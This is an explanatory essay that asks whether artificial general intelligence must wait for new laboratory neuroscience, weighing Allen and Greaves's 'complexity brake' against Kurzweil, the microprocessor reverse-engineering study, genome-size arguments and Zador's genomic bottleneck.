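# Does Building Artificial General Intelligence Have to Wait for Neuroscience?

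## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of cognitive work that people do. Forecasters disagree about what its builders still need. Some think they need an explanation of how the brain works, and that only laboratory neuroscience can provide it, partly with instruments that nobody has built yet. Others think algorithms, computing power and data will be enough.

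The best-known statement of the case for neuroscience is "The Singularity Isn't Near", an essay published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and later founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science, wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to far surpass human intelligence around 2045. *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of reading notes, quotes their central sentence: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" for such machines. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine. In the extracts reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he treats neuroscience as helpful but not necessary. He hopes that brain research will yield "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work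 in AI", but says that much of AI has advanced without significant insight into the brain.

### Neurons, regions and levels of explanation

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends electrical signals, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power would match a human brain. He put the brain at about 100 billion neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, or about 500 trillion synapses in total. Kurzweil's 2011 figure was nearer 100 trillion, so the total is known only to within a factor of several.

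The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. It does most of the processing that sets people apart intellectually from other animals. The subcortical regions beneath it, including the hypothalamus and the brainstem, hold many of the circuits for inborn drives and reactions. The hippocampus, an evolutionarily older structure under the cortex, matters for memory because people who lose it can no longer learn new facts.

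Understanding the brain can mean at least three things, which David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated in a 1982 book. Understanding a system at the computational level means knowing what it achieves and why that is useful. At the algorithmic level, it means knowing what procedure the system follows, and at the implementation level, how cells and molecules carry out that procedure.

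In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the muscles of the stomach. At the computational level, the circuit simply produces a steady rhythm, so that the stomach keeps working on the food. Several procedures could produce that rhythm. Two groups of cells might take turns inhibiting each other, or a single cell might charge up and discharge like a timer and pull the others along. The implementation is the particular ion channels and chemical messengers the animal uses. A programmer who needs a rhythm can write one in a single line of code without knowing these details, but explaining the animal's circuit is harder. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, quotes a history of neuroscience on this point. According to that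 history, biologists have long had the circuit's connectome, the map of its neurons and synapses, but after decades of work still cannot fully explain how it functions. Byrnes adds that he has not checked the history's references.

That line of code shares only the computational level with the lobster. It need not follow the same procedure or use the same chemistry. Byrnes thinks that what the cortex does will also prove separable from its biology, though he is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. Brain-like AGI, in this sense, would use the brain's main learning and decision algorithms without copying its cells.

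### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves thought software was the harder part of the problem. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarizes their essay in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. According to the summary, the essay describes three ways to get the software: reach a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045.

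Understanding the brain requires, by definition, wet-lab neuroscience, meaning experiments on living or preserved nervous tissue. Even theorists who do no experiments themselves rely on data from people who do. This leaves open how much new laboratory work is needed, since some of the necessary findings may already be published.

Duplicating a brain also requires tissue to scan. Whole brain emulation, as this is usually called, means scanning a particular brain and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. People disagree about what a builder needs besides the scan. Allen and Greaves compared the task to simulating a bird's flight, which would require knowing how the bird's parts work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. The economist Robin Hanson found this confused. In *Allen & Greaves On Ems* he answered that a copier needs understanding only to decide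 which details to leave out, so one who can keep every detail doesn't need it, just as people can replay songs without understanding music. If Hanson is right, emulation needs no theory of cognition, but it still needs a scanner and measurements of how the cells behave.

Building an equivalent from scratch involves no wet-lab work by definition. Any one of the routes would be enough to reach AGI, so new neuroscience is necessary only if the from-scratch route cannot work.

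Allen and Greaves do not quite rule out reaching AGI without waiting for neuroscience. In the long extracts that Wladawsky-Berger (2015) reprints, they write that AI research seems to require "many more discoveries, some new Nobel-quality theories". They also expect AI to be slowed, as neuroscience is, by a "complexity brake", the tendency of each advance in understanding to reveal more that needs understanding. This is a reason to expect AGI to take a long time, but not to think it depends on laboratory work, and they grant that AI "might ultimately end up being the route to the singularity". Even their stricter sentence, about a deep understanding of cognition, does not make neuroscience a requirement, since psychologists and AI researchers also study cognition, most of them without using tissue.

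### Two kinds of experiment

Building AGI "from scratch" still takes experiments as well as theory, because AI researchers learn what works by training or testing models. For example, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams in its 2025 contest. The best entry scored 24% on the hidden problems.

Such computer experiments can overturn the expectations of the people who design them. ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and the foundation expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it solved. It then tested GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's own system for carrying its reasoning forward, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of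 the levels. Reflection alone could not have settled the matter. It took an experiment on people, because the human baseline came from about 500 members of the public playing the games, but it took no wet-lab work.

Some work combines computing with laboratory neuroscience. The Blue Brain project, which began in 2005, set out to build a software replica of a column of cortex containing 10,000 neurons. The simulation runs on a computer, but it can't be a replica without measurements of real tissue. For estimating when AGI will arrive, work like this has to wait for laboratory results.

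Probably nobody will deduce the design of a general intelligence from first principles, and a great deal of trial and error probably lies ahead. That is a reason to expect many experiments, but people often wrongly treat it as a reason to expect many experiments on brains. Experiments on machines and on brains also proceed at different speeds. A laboratory with more machines can run more training trials at once, whereas Allen and Greaves had in mind the "slow grind-it-out lab work" of testing theories about the living brain.

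### Four claims about neuroscience and AGI

People who say that AGI "needs" neuroscience may mean any of four things, and what would prove them wrong differs in each case.

| Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| (a) Necessity: nobody can build AGI without new findings about the brain. | Somebody builds AGI using no brain finding more recent than the claim itself. |
| (b) Speed: AGI is possible without new neuroscience, but neuroscience is the fastest way to it. | AGI arrives by another route while the brain research is still unfinished. |
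| (c) Frugality: new neuroscience is necessary only for AI that is as sparing with energy and data as a brain. | An AI matches a person's abilities on a brain's budget of power and experience, with no new brain findings behind it. |
| (d) Safety: AGI can come without new neuroscience, but safe AGI cannot. | AGI stays safe through long and wide use, and its makers relied on no new brain findings to keep it so. |

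The necessity claim is that AGI requires new findings from neuroscience, so it must specify the date after which a finding counts as new. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from biology in the 1940s, but that does not show that AI must now wait for more. A single working AGI built without new findings would refute the claim, but no number of years without AGI could establish it, since the delay might have some other cause.

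Neuroscience could be necessary for AGI without being the bottleneck. A step is the bottleneck if AGI requires it and finishing it sooner would bring AGI sooner. Suppose AGI required a neuroscience discovery that a laboratory will make next year and a computer that engineers will finish in ten years. The discovery would be necessary, but making it earlier would not bring AGI any sooner.

Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves comes close to the speed claim. When Bostrom wrote in the 1990s that human-level AI probably required further advances in neuroscience, he was speaking of one approach, a network that imitates the brain's learning rules and initial wiring. His "wild guess" of fifteen years was for learning the basic principles, which he distinguished from fully understanding the brain. The speed claim is the hardest of the four to refute, because even if AGI came first by another route,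 defenders of the claim could reply that brain research would have got there sooner with more money.

The brain's clearest advantage is its frugality. It runs on about 20 watts. ARC Prize put the cost of powering a brain through a 90-minute test session, enough for about nine games, at 0.6 cents, while Astra's runs through the benchmark cost $17,000 or more each. (The comparison is loose because the larger figure is a price for computing, not an energy bill.) Byrnes doubts that this bears on whether AGI is possible. He estimates that a computer could be roughly 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain, drawing some 200 kilowatts, before its electricity cost as much per hour as the minimum wage where he lives. One of his readers argued that AGI itself would not require chips that work like spiking neurons, but that AGI with anything near a brain's efficiency would, which fits the frugality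 claim fairly well.

On safety, Byrnes holds a weaker version of (d). He suspects that the inborn machinery behind human social instincts is hard to understand and unnecessary for building AGI, but that understanding it would be "awfully helpful" to anyone who wants AGI to share human aims. This view is a good reason to fund neuroscience, but not to expect AGI to arrive later.

### Which AGI?

All of this assumes that people would recognise AGI when it arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, announced that it had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

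Several definitions of AGI have been published, however. OpenAI's Charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory based on a century of test data, and makes each ability worth ten points out of a hundred. This definition is the closest to the broad sense of AGI as AI that can do the full range of people's cognitive work. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

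The choice among them can decide the necessity claim outright. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that February, answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. Anyone who accepts those standards must reject the necessity claim for every brain finding made since, because nothing discovered after a machine exists can have been necessary for building it. (The claim as Allen and Greaves made it in 2011 is a different matter, and depends on what the builders used in the years between.)

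Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the claim stays open. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) at 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from experience and keep it. Much stronger models have appeared since, but as long as none scores 100, someone can argue that the last missing ability awaits a discovery about, say, the hippocampus. Whether this is plausible depends only on the evidence about that ability.

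Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the problem more systematically by testing one claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, it passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and learning-based definitions, and could not be judged under the economic ones without data on how far AI was replacing labour. One person did the scoring, and the evidence is now old, but the disagreement between definitions does not depend on any one model.

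Definitions of AGI that include efficiency make the necessity claim harder to refute. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several models at 96% or more on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation had already declined to call Astra AGI because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the world outside them. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, asks for something stricter. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports Bach's view that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple queries. Such a system would have high sample efficiency, meaning that it would learn a lot from little data. If the definition of AGI includes that condition, the frugality claim becomes part of the necessity claim, and no system that learns from vastly more text than a person could ever read can refute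 it, however much the system can do.

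## The argument that brain research must come first

In the late 1990s Bostrom thought neuroscience might give AI what it needed by about 2012. He had in mind a network that would learn as a child does, by interacting with people and objects. Its builders would need a fast enough computer, a rich stream of sensory input, the right learning rules and a suitable initial architecture, meaning the wiring a brain has before it learns anything. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply the input, and he looked to neuroscience for the learning rules and the architecture.

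A learning rule determines how experience changes the strength of each connection. Engineers at the time mostly used backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the network to adjust the connections. Bostrom wrote that this was fine for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", and he didn't see where a learner in the real world would get such detailed corrections. He thought Hebbian learning was more realistic. Under that rule, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. He thought it would have to be combined with learning by reward, and perhaps with undiscovered rules, but he guessed that the brain used very few rules, maybe two or three.

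Later progress in AI has weakened this part of his case. Developers still use backpropagation to train the largest AI models, which have far more than a few thousand neurons. Text turned out to supply the detailed corrections, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word.

The architecture worried him more. If every mental ability depended on its own intricate inborn circuit, builders would have to copy an enormous amount of detail from the brain. He thought this unlikely, mostly because the cortex is adaptable. When experimenters rerouted visual input into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. In Braille readers blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can process touch. The cortex also looks much the same across regions and species, and the human line outgrew other animals too quickly for evolution to have built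 much specific content into the cortex. He concluded that the amount of neuroscience a builder needs "may be very limited", and his fifteen-year guess covered only that amount.

He also counted on researchers being able to record from many electrodes at once, connect neurons to chips, scan brains better and use drugs that act on only one subtype of receptor. Some of these tools arrived, such as the Neuropixels probe, which records from hundreds of neurons at a time. But neuroscientists had not agreed on the brain's learning rules by 2012. Bostrom had already grown more cautious by then. In a 2005 postscript he saw neuroscience moving at "a rapid clip" but no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. The missed date is some evidence that neuroscience moves more slowly than its admirers expect, even when the goal is modest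 and the tools arrive.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves asked for far more than basic principles. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* quotes them describing scientists as "just scraping the surface" of human cognition. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their argument that meeting Kurzweil's date of 2045 would require a massive acceleration of progress "in understanding every facet of the human brain".

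They gave two reasons why it wouldn't. One was that science advances irregularly, with conceptual breakthroughs that come at unpredictable times, some of which force researchers to reopen questions they thought they had settled. AI Impacts lists the essay's examples from brain science: the discoveries that use can lastingly strengthen synapses, that the cortex is organised in columns, and that the adult brain can rewire itself.

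The other was the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves thought that evolution had refined each circuit in the brain individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Researchers who look more closely therefore find more variation, need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and have to go back and revise what they believed. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, reprints the passage in which Allen and Greaves write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". (Kurzweil replied that the genome is far too small to specify so many unique circuits.)

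The brake also explains why they expected so little from wiring diagrams. A map of the connections leaves out what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Their comparison with bird flight, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes, describes a similar omission.

Allen and Greaves did not think the brain would stay mysterious for ever. In the extract given in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they expect the growth in complexity to end one day, because the brain is "a finite set of neurons" that obeys physical principles. The argument is about delay. To conclude that laboratory neuroscience sets the date of AGI, it needs five premises:

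1. Nobody can write the software for AGI without first understanding how a general intelligence works.
2. That understanding has to come from the brain, the only general intelligence anyone can study.
3. Neuroscientists do not yet know enough about the brain to provide it.
4. Only new experiments on nervous tissue, some of them with instruments that nobody has built, will provide it.
5. Those experiments will take longer than anything else AGI requires.

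### Building without understanding

The premise that builders must first understand what they build drew criticism within days of the essay's appearance. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) argued, much as Hanson did, that people can scan, model and simulate systems they don't understand.

Hobbyists and engineers have done something close to this with a computer chip. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how a team called Visual6502 stripped the casing from a 1970s processor, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. The team did not need a theory of how the chip plays Donkey Kong to trace and copy the circuit, but they did need to know how a single transistor responds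 to its inputs. That requirement supports Allen and Greaves's argument, because nobody can yet state the equivalent for every neuron and synapse in a brain.

Artificial neural networks are a more direct counterexample, since they don't depend on copying anything. Jonas and Kording list them among the systems that scientists are now trying to reverse-engineer. Engineers got them working first, and explanations of how they work are still incomplete. A defender of the premise can reply that none of those networks was an AGI, and that the remaining steps do require understanding. That is possible, but it is a much narrower claim than Allen and Greaves made, and the defender has to say which steps require it.

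The idea that the understanding must come from the brain has a better argument behind it than the lack of other examples. James DiCarlo, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made it in MIT's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, which first appeared in *Wired* in February 2018. He argued that many different algorithms might account for a single ability, such as recognising objects, so engineers who ignore the brain have a very large number of candidates to search. Measurements of real neurons tell them where to look. This is a good reason to think that brain data would save time, but it doesn't make the data necessary. An engineer who can test candidates easily enough may find a working algorithm anyway, especially if many algorithms really would do the job.

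### Thirty neurons in a crab

Much stronger evidence supports the claim that neuroscientists don't yet know enough about how brains work. They have trouble understanding even nervous systems far smaller than a human's.

In the mid-twentieth century, researchers began studying simple invertebrate nervous systems, hoping that the small number of neurons would make them manageable. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide* describes the plan to combine each neuron's anatomy with electrical measurements to obtain a "functional wiring diagram" that would explain behaviour. The stomatogastric ganglion, which has about thirty neurons, was among the most promising cases. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, it produces two rhythms that move different regions of the stomach, one repeating about once a second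 and the other every 5 to 15 seconds.

Besides the connectome, researchers know which neurons set the pace of the faster rhythm in the crab *Cancer borealis*. They are the anterior burster and two others with strong electrical links to it, and all three fire together.

The wiring diagram was still not enough, because it left out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave. *Dopamine*, a review of that chemical's effects on movement circuits, reports that dopamine alone alters several of the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, the strength of the synapses, and even the part of the nerve fibre where signals start. Neuromodulators can change which of the two rhythms a neuron takes part in, so the same wiring does different jobs at different times. Researchers were still working on this in 2025, when *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit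 modulation* described applying crab blood to the isolated ganglion to study how hormones affect it.

A larger map would have the same gaps. *In Silico*, an essay on the future of brain modelling, discusses a proposal to map every neuron and synapse in a mouse. It warns that models built on this map could be severely limited without data on ion channels, direct electrical links between cells, and neuromodulation.

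How much this matters to someone building AGI depends on what they want to learn from the crab's circuit. Researchers are still some way from a complete account of the ganglion, but they already understand the principle of the pacemaker. The neuromodulators are harder to dismiss as chemical detail, because they change what the circuit does. Someone copying the brain's algorithms would need to know what this switching achieves, but probably not which molecule does it. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, a critique of brain mapping, notes that biology has many cases where one circuit performs different functions and where different circuits perform the same one. Both facts make it hard for a scientist to infer function from a map, but the second helps an engineer, who needs only one circuit that works.

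### A chip with nothing hidden

Many neuroscientists believe that they would understand the brain if better instruments gave them more data. Jonas and Kording tested this by treating a simulated chip as if it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which had powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's game console. The simulation gave them better access to the chip than any neuroscientist has to an animal's brain. They could read the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and remove any transistor. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three kinds of behaviour. Because engineers know exactly how the chip works, Jonas and Kording could check whether each result was correct.

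| Method borrowed from neuroscience | Result on the chip | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting components into types by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type. |
| Removing single transistors | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games; some stopped only one game | No transistor belongs to a game. Each helps with simple operations such as addition. |
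| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The ones examined have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in recordings from brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation. |
| Inferring which region influences which from the timing of their activity | Some real influences, along with false and missing ones | In Pitfall, for example, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, two parts that hold data. |
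| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information. |

None of the methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that adds or subtracts them. An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, made a similar point. In it, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the video card is necessary for video, but she gets no closer to knowing how a computer works.

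A brain differs from a processor in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They used standard methods from graduate courses, and newer ones might do better. They simulated only the start-up of each game. They also concede that removing transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A processor is also an awkward test case because the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in the program, not the wiring. But the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain. It is deterministic and tiny, it has one kind of component where a brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and nothing about it was hidden.

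The study does show how hard the brain will be to understand, which is why people often cite it, but it also counts against the idea that progress depends on new instruments. Jonas and Kording had, in effect, every instrument a neuroscientist could want, and still had no way to get from the data to an explanation. The neuroscientist Eve Marder had already suggested in *Understanding Brains* (2015) that as technology produces more data, intuition about how to analyse them may matter more. If neuroscience lacks theory and analytical methods, computers can do some of the missing work. Jonas and Kording recommend developing methods on simulated chips, where researchers can check the answers, before trusting those methods on brains.

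### How slow is slow?

Even if the laboratory findings are necessary, they set the date of AGI only if they take longer than everything else. Allen and Greaves supported this claim with examples but no measurements, which is AI Impacts' main criticism. We can't tell whether progress will reach a particular point by 2045 just by knowing that it is slow and has far to go. We would need comparable measures of what brain science and AI have achieved and how fast each is moving. AI Impacts adds that other people with at least as much expertise disagree with Allen and Greaves about the pace.

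The brake is hard to measure because something like it appears in many fields. The economist Arnold Kling thinks it also applies to cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had seemed hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. Both are right about Newton, which suggests that a field can grow more complicated while its most useful principles become simple enough to teach.

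Christof Koch, who was chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, did put a number on the difficulty. His paper *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), supported by the Allen family's foundation, argued that to understand a living system completely, researchers would have to probe a large fraction of the interactions among its parts, by experiment or by computer. The calculation uses Bell numbers, which count the ways of dividing a set of things into groups, as the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Three parts can be grouped in five ways (all together, all separate, or any one alone with the other two paired), and ten parts can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

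The calculation treats the visual cortex as two million components, which gives a Bell number with more than nine million digits. Koch assumed that the technology for studying interactions would keep improving exponentially, as computer chips have, and still estimated that the task would take on the order of ten million years. Exponential improvement helps so little because capacity has to double more than three times for each additional digit.

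This is useless as an estimate of how long anyone will have to wait, because hardly anything that people understand would pass the same test. The Bell number for the 3,510 transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip has more than 8,000 digits, yet undergraduates understand the chip. They do this by thinking in modules, such as registers and adders, and ignoring nearly all the possible combinations of transistors. Koch also saw that if the brain consists of modules, researchers need to study only the interactions between them. Jogalekar thinks this is more feasible but would still take a very long time, because nobody knows how many modules the brain has or where their edges are, and the modules may change from moment to moment. Neurons in the crab's ganglion move between rhythms, which gives some support to that last worry.

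Koch was also writing about complete understanding of the brain, whereas Bostrom had asked only for enough to build AI. Koch's calculation can't be used to estimate how long that smaller task would take. Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too, so brain research could be necessary and slow without being the bottleneck.

### The case in 2025 and 2026

More recent appeals for brain research make milder claims. In December 2024, a former manager of MICrONS, a five-year US government programme that developed tools for mapping neural circuits, called for a private institute devoted to intelligence. *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, published in The Transmitter, asks for at least $1 billion to start. The institute would pay for recordings of every cell in a brain during complex behaviour, maps of how neurons interact with the brain's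 supporting cells, and whole-brain simulations of thinking. The former manager predicts that it could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, then use the findings to develop language models that reason better.

This is the speed claim, since it presents neuroscience as a way to improve existing AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the complexity brake. The author blames the slow pace on scattered funding, noting that the recent complete map of a fruit fly brain depended on three funders whose support happened to coincide. If money and coordination can remove the delay, the brain's complexity isn't the main cause of it. The prediction came from someone arguing for a new institute, but it will be fairly easy to check around the end of 2029. Meanwhile, language models have become much better at reasoning, even without the map.

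Not every neuroscientist wants such an institute. Another essay in The Transmitter argues that any single large bet is likely to fail, so the field should try more ideas and build a consensus before committing to one. It endorses medium-sized projects such as Neuropixels. The disagreement matters for AGI because anyone who predicts that AGI must wait for a laboratory discovery should be able to name that discovery, and neuroscientists have not agreed on where to look.

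In a 2018 article, DiCarlo described brain research as possibly "a faster and safer route to real AI". The article also listed things that no artificial system could do at the time, including using language to communicate, writing poetry and creating mathematics. AI systems now do all of these. In a more recent statement from MIT, DiCarlo says that the next decade's advances in understanding human intelligence "will reshape what we call AI", which could happen even if AGI arrives first.

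The frugality claim has financial backing from Jeff Bezos, who is funding Thomas Reardon's search for the brain's "core algorithm." Reardon wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less. In the June 2026 *WIRED* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, he complains that language models use too much power and data. Most of this concerns the resources needed to build and run AI. But Reardon also objects that the models stop learning once their training ends, which is closer to the necessity claim, because under a definition like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can't store new experience isn't an AGI, regardless of the resources it uses.

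## How much a builder would need to know about the brain

A builder of AGI needs something closer to Reardon's core algorithm than to Koch's complete understanding, though it may be less neat than a single algorithm. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes suggests that knowing enough to build brain-like AGI is like knowing how to train an image-recognition network, while understanding the whole brain is like understanding the network after training. The training procedure is far simpler than the trained network.

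The comparison helps only if a fairly short set of instructions can also produce a brain. One way to check is to measure how much information the genome contains.

### Counting the letters of the genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 775 megabytes. Kurzweil argued that the brain's inborn design can't be longer than the genome that produces it. It should be much shorter, because the genome is highly repetitive and also contains instructions for other organs. In 2010 he compressed the genome to 50 million bytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and converted the result into about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers reprints the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* and calls its premise "utterly false".

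Kurzweil put the whole genome at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, but at 12 million in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). The difference hardly matters here, since even the uncompressed genome would fit on a cheap memory stick.

Myers's main objection is that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, not a blueprint. The brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. By Kurzweil's arithmetic it comes to about 12 bytes, but biologists learned what it does only by altering proteins and measuring the effects on others. *The Genomic Code* (2024) makes the same point in more recent terms, treating the genome as a compressed model of the organism that evolution has encoded and each embryo has to decode.

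This means that the 775-megabyte limit strictly applies to the genome together with whatever reads it, including a fertilised egg and the laws of chemistry. Anyone who tried to grow a simulated brain from its DNA would have to simulate all of that, and Myers is right that Kurzweil made it sound easy. But a builder of brain-like AGI doesn't need to grow cells. Nobody knows how much longer the design might become if it were rewritten as ordinary software, but the calculation still has some force against the people Kurzweil was answering, who expected trillions of lines of code.

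Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, added a comparison with computer chips, where counting the transistors in a processor doesn't tell you how much information is in all the games and operating systems that run on it. This is a good reason not to apply the limit to an adult brain, which has a lifetime of learning in it, but not a reason to reject it for a brain that has yet to learn anything. Myers also says that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. If so, they come from chance or experience. Someone copying a particular person's brain would need to reproduce those differences, but someone building a new mind could leave them to chance and experience.

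The calculation does not help anyone find the design. A sixteen-character password takes up only sixteen bytes, but it is still hard to guess if you have forgotten it. There are 2 to the power of 200 million possible files of 25 million bytes. Kurzweil replied to Myers that he never meant the calculation as a strategy for reverse-engineering the brain. So Myers was still right to complain that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people already knew or how much they still needed to know.

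### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, drew a different lesson from the genome's small size. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he calculated how much information it would take to record a complete wiring diagram. Each connection could go to any of 10^11 neurons, so recording its destination takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. A brain with 10^14 connections therefore needs about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or some 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and Bostrom's higher count of synapses would make it three million times.

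The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list every connection among its 302 neurons, and the wiring is nearly the same in every individual. A mammal's genome can hold only rules for wiring, such as which kinds of cell connect to which. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He thinks the rules are valuable because evolution tested them on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. They would explain why a colt can walk within hours of birth, and why young deer mice dig their own species' style of burrow even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

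Zador and Kurzweil could both be right, since a short set of rules may also be a very good one. But Zador also argues that people define general intelligence so closely around human abilities that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain can achieve it". He hopes that maps of cortical circuits will supply the structure. The bottleneck limits how much inborn structure a brain has, but it doesn't follow that no other structure would work. In 2019 Zador could support his claim by saying that artificial networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but few people would say that now.

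Zador's account suggests that a builder might get inborn structure without a laboratory. He points out that training an artificial network does the job of evolution as well as learning, so a computer can search for useful wiring rules too. He and three colleagues tried this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to read handwritten digits, and a much smaller network to act as its genome. Given labels for any two neurons in the large network, the small one returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network a little, fitted the small one to the result, and then used the small one to regenerate the large one.

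The final genome contained about 2,000 numbers. The network it generated read digits with 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. For the video game BeamRider, the genome could be about 3,500 times smaller than the network with almost no loss of the network's starting skill.

On colour photographs, the compressed networks started with higher accuracy than networks with random starting weights, but improved at the same rate. A genome made for digits slightly slowed learning when the task changed to pictures of clothing. The best result came from the lowest layer of the photograph network, which picks out simple visual features. A network that reused a compressed version of that layer to read house numbers reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for one that reused an uncompressed copy.

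These were small networks on easy tasks, so they give only modest support to the idea that inborn structure explains rapid learning. Still, Shuvaev and colleagues took the idea of a bottleneck from biology and found all the wiring rules by computer experiment. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) lists several more methods for growing artificial networks from compact rules.

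### Does the cortex run one algorithm?

A builder would have much less to learn if the whole cortex used roughly the same procedure, an idea known as cortical uniformity. Byrnes defends it in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He thinks that anyone who really understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding the rest.

The rewired ferrets that Bostrom mentioned are the most striking evidence. Mriganka Sur and colleagues first reported on them in 1988. In newborn animals, they redirected nerve fibres from the eye into a part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. A normal auditory cortex has a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* reported that the rewired animals' auditory cortex had a two-dimensional map of the retina.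 The rewired cortex also developed patches of cells that preferred lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does.

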